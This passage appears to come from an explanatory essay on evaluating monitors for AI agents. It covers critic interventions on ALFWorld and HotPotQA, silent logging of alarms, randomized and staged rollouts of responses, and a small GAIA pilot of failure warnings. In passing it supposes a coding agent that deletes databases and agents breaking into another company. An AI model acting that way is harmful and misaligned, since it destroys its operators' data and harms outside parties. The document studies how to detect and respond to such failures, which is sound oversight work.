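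The formula also identifies cases where intervention should help. In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, an agent failed 89 percent of the time, r was about 12 percent and d was about 56 percent. Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain because the agent's failure rate was above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82 percent. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best set-up raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

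The prediction was correct, but a 50-task pilot gives a poor estimate of d when only about five tasks succeed in each pass. Chance also affects the separate values of r and d. An agent that solves a task half the time will sometimes succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even without a critic, and the method counts that as a disruption. A second set of runs without the critic would show how many changes happen by chance.

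Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic with perfect predictions would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. They also tried intervening at random, as often as the critic did. With Qwen, the success rate was 49 percent with random interventions, 51 percent with the critic and 57 percent when the agent was left alone, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all. Running each task twice and having a perfect judge choose the better answer would have gained 7 to 11 points. The result fits the finding of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues that stopping runs to save tokens is worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

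Both response methods were crude, and failure in these tests meant only a wrong answer. If a disrupted run loses an hour and a failed one loses a database, a lower success rate might be acceptable. But a company has to measure the drop in success rate, because it can't be read from the critic's AUROC.

### Measuring an alarm that people respond to

A company can keep responses to alarms from affecting its record by logging the alarms without sending them to anyone. The log then shows the monitor's true recall, false-alarm rate and precision. It can't show whether responding to an alarm would help, and the MiniMax result is a good reason not to assume that it would.

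When a run raises an alarm, software can randomly decide whether anyone responds. The runs without a response then show how often failure follows an alarm, and the difference in failure rates between the two groups is the effect of responding. If checking a run after a burst of errors lowers the coding agent's deletion rate from 5 to 1 percent, the company would need about 280 runs in each group to detect that drop, as in the replay experiment. At 180 bursts a month, that would take just over three months.

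Some responses, such as a new night shift of engineers, can't easily be randomized for each run. In a staged rollout, the company instead introduces the response to one team at a time, in random order, while the monitor runs silently for the teams still waiting. Every team eventually gets the response, which makes the plan easier to accept. Analysts have to compare teams within the same month, because the agent and its work may change during the rollout. With six teams, they also have only six randomized units to compare, even if those teams produce thousands of runs.

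All three designs withhold a response from somebody. In the trial of the coding agent, the group without a response would lose about 14 databases, and checking those runs would have saved about 11 of them. The company could avoid these losses by running the trial on copies of the databases, but a hospital can't do the same with patients.

Withholding a response is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the response helps, the harm is reversible, and the people who might be harmed have agreed. It is indefensible when staff have good reason to think that agents are breaking into another company. Even in a silent trial, someone must receive the alarm when a score passes a set limit. In cases between these, a company can respond to every high score and randomise only the middling ones, or choose at random between two responses, such as pausing the agent and having an engineer watch it. Either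 option protects more people, but the company learns less from it. Randomising only the middling scores, for example, doesn't show how well a response works on the most dangerous runs.

### A pilot with one warned failure

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings for loops, missing evidence and similar problems in a team of three agents. On 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, 67 runs ended without a usable answer. The software had raised at least one warning in 56 of those runs, and on average 58 percent of a run's tokens came after the first warning, which seems to leave plenty of room to respond.

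They then tried a response to the warnings on ten questions of medium difficulty. Agents had to vary their search after a warning about a loop, and open a source after a warning about evidence. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 (62 percent) for all medium questions without the response. In failed runs that had a warning, the share of tokens used after the warning fell from 64 to 30 percent.

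The second comparison rests on a single run, because only one of the two failures in the pilot had a warning. It would be hard to interpret even with more runs, because if the response rescues some of them, the failures that remain are a different group from the failures without it. The first comparison is weak too, because with a success rate of 62 percent, eight or more successes in ten would happen about one time in five even if the response had no effect. Usable answers can also be wrong. In a separate check of 30 usable answers, a language model rated only 12 as correct.

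Li and colleagues call the comparison directional and say the pilot is too small to estimate the trade-off between accuracy and cost. A study would need about 100 questions with the response and 100 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 62 to 80 percent.
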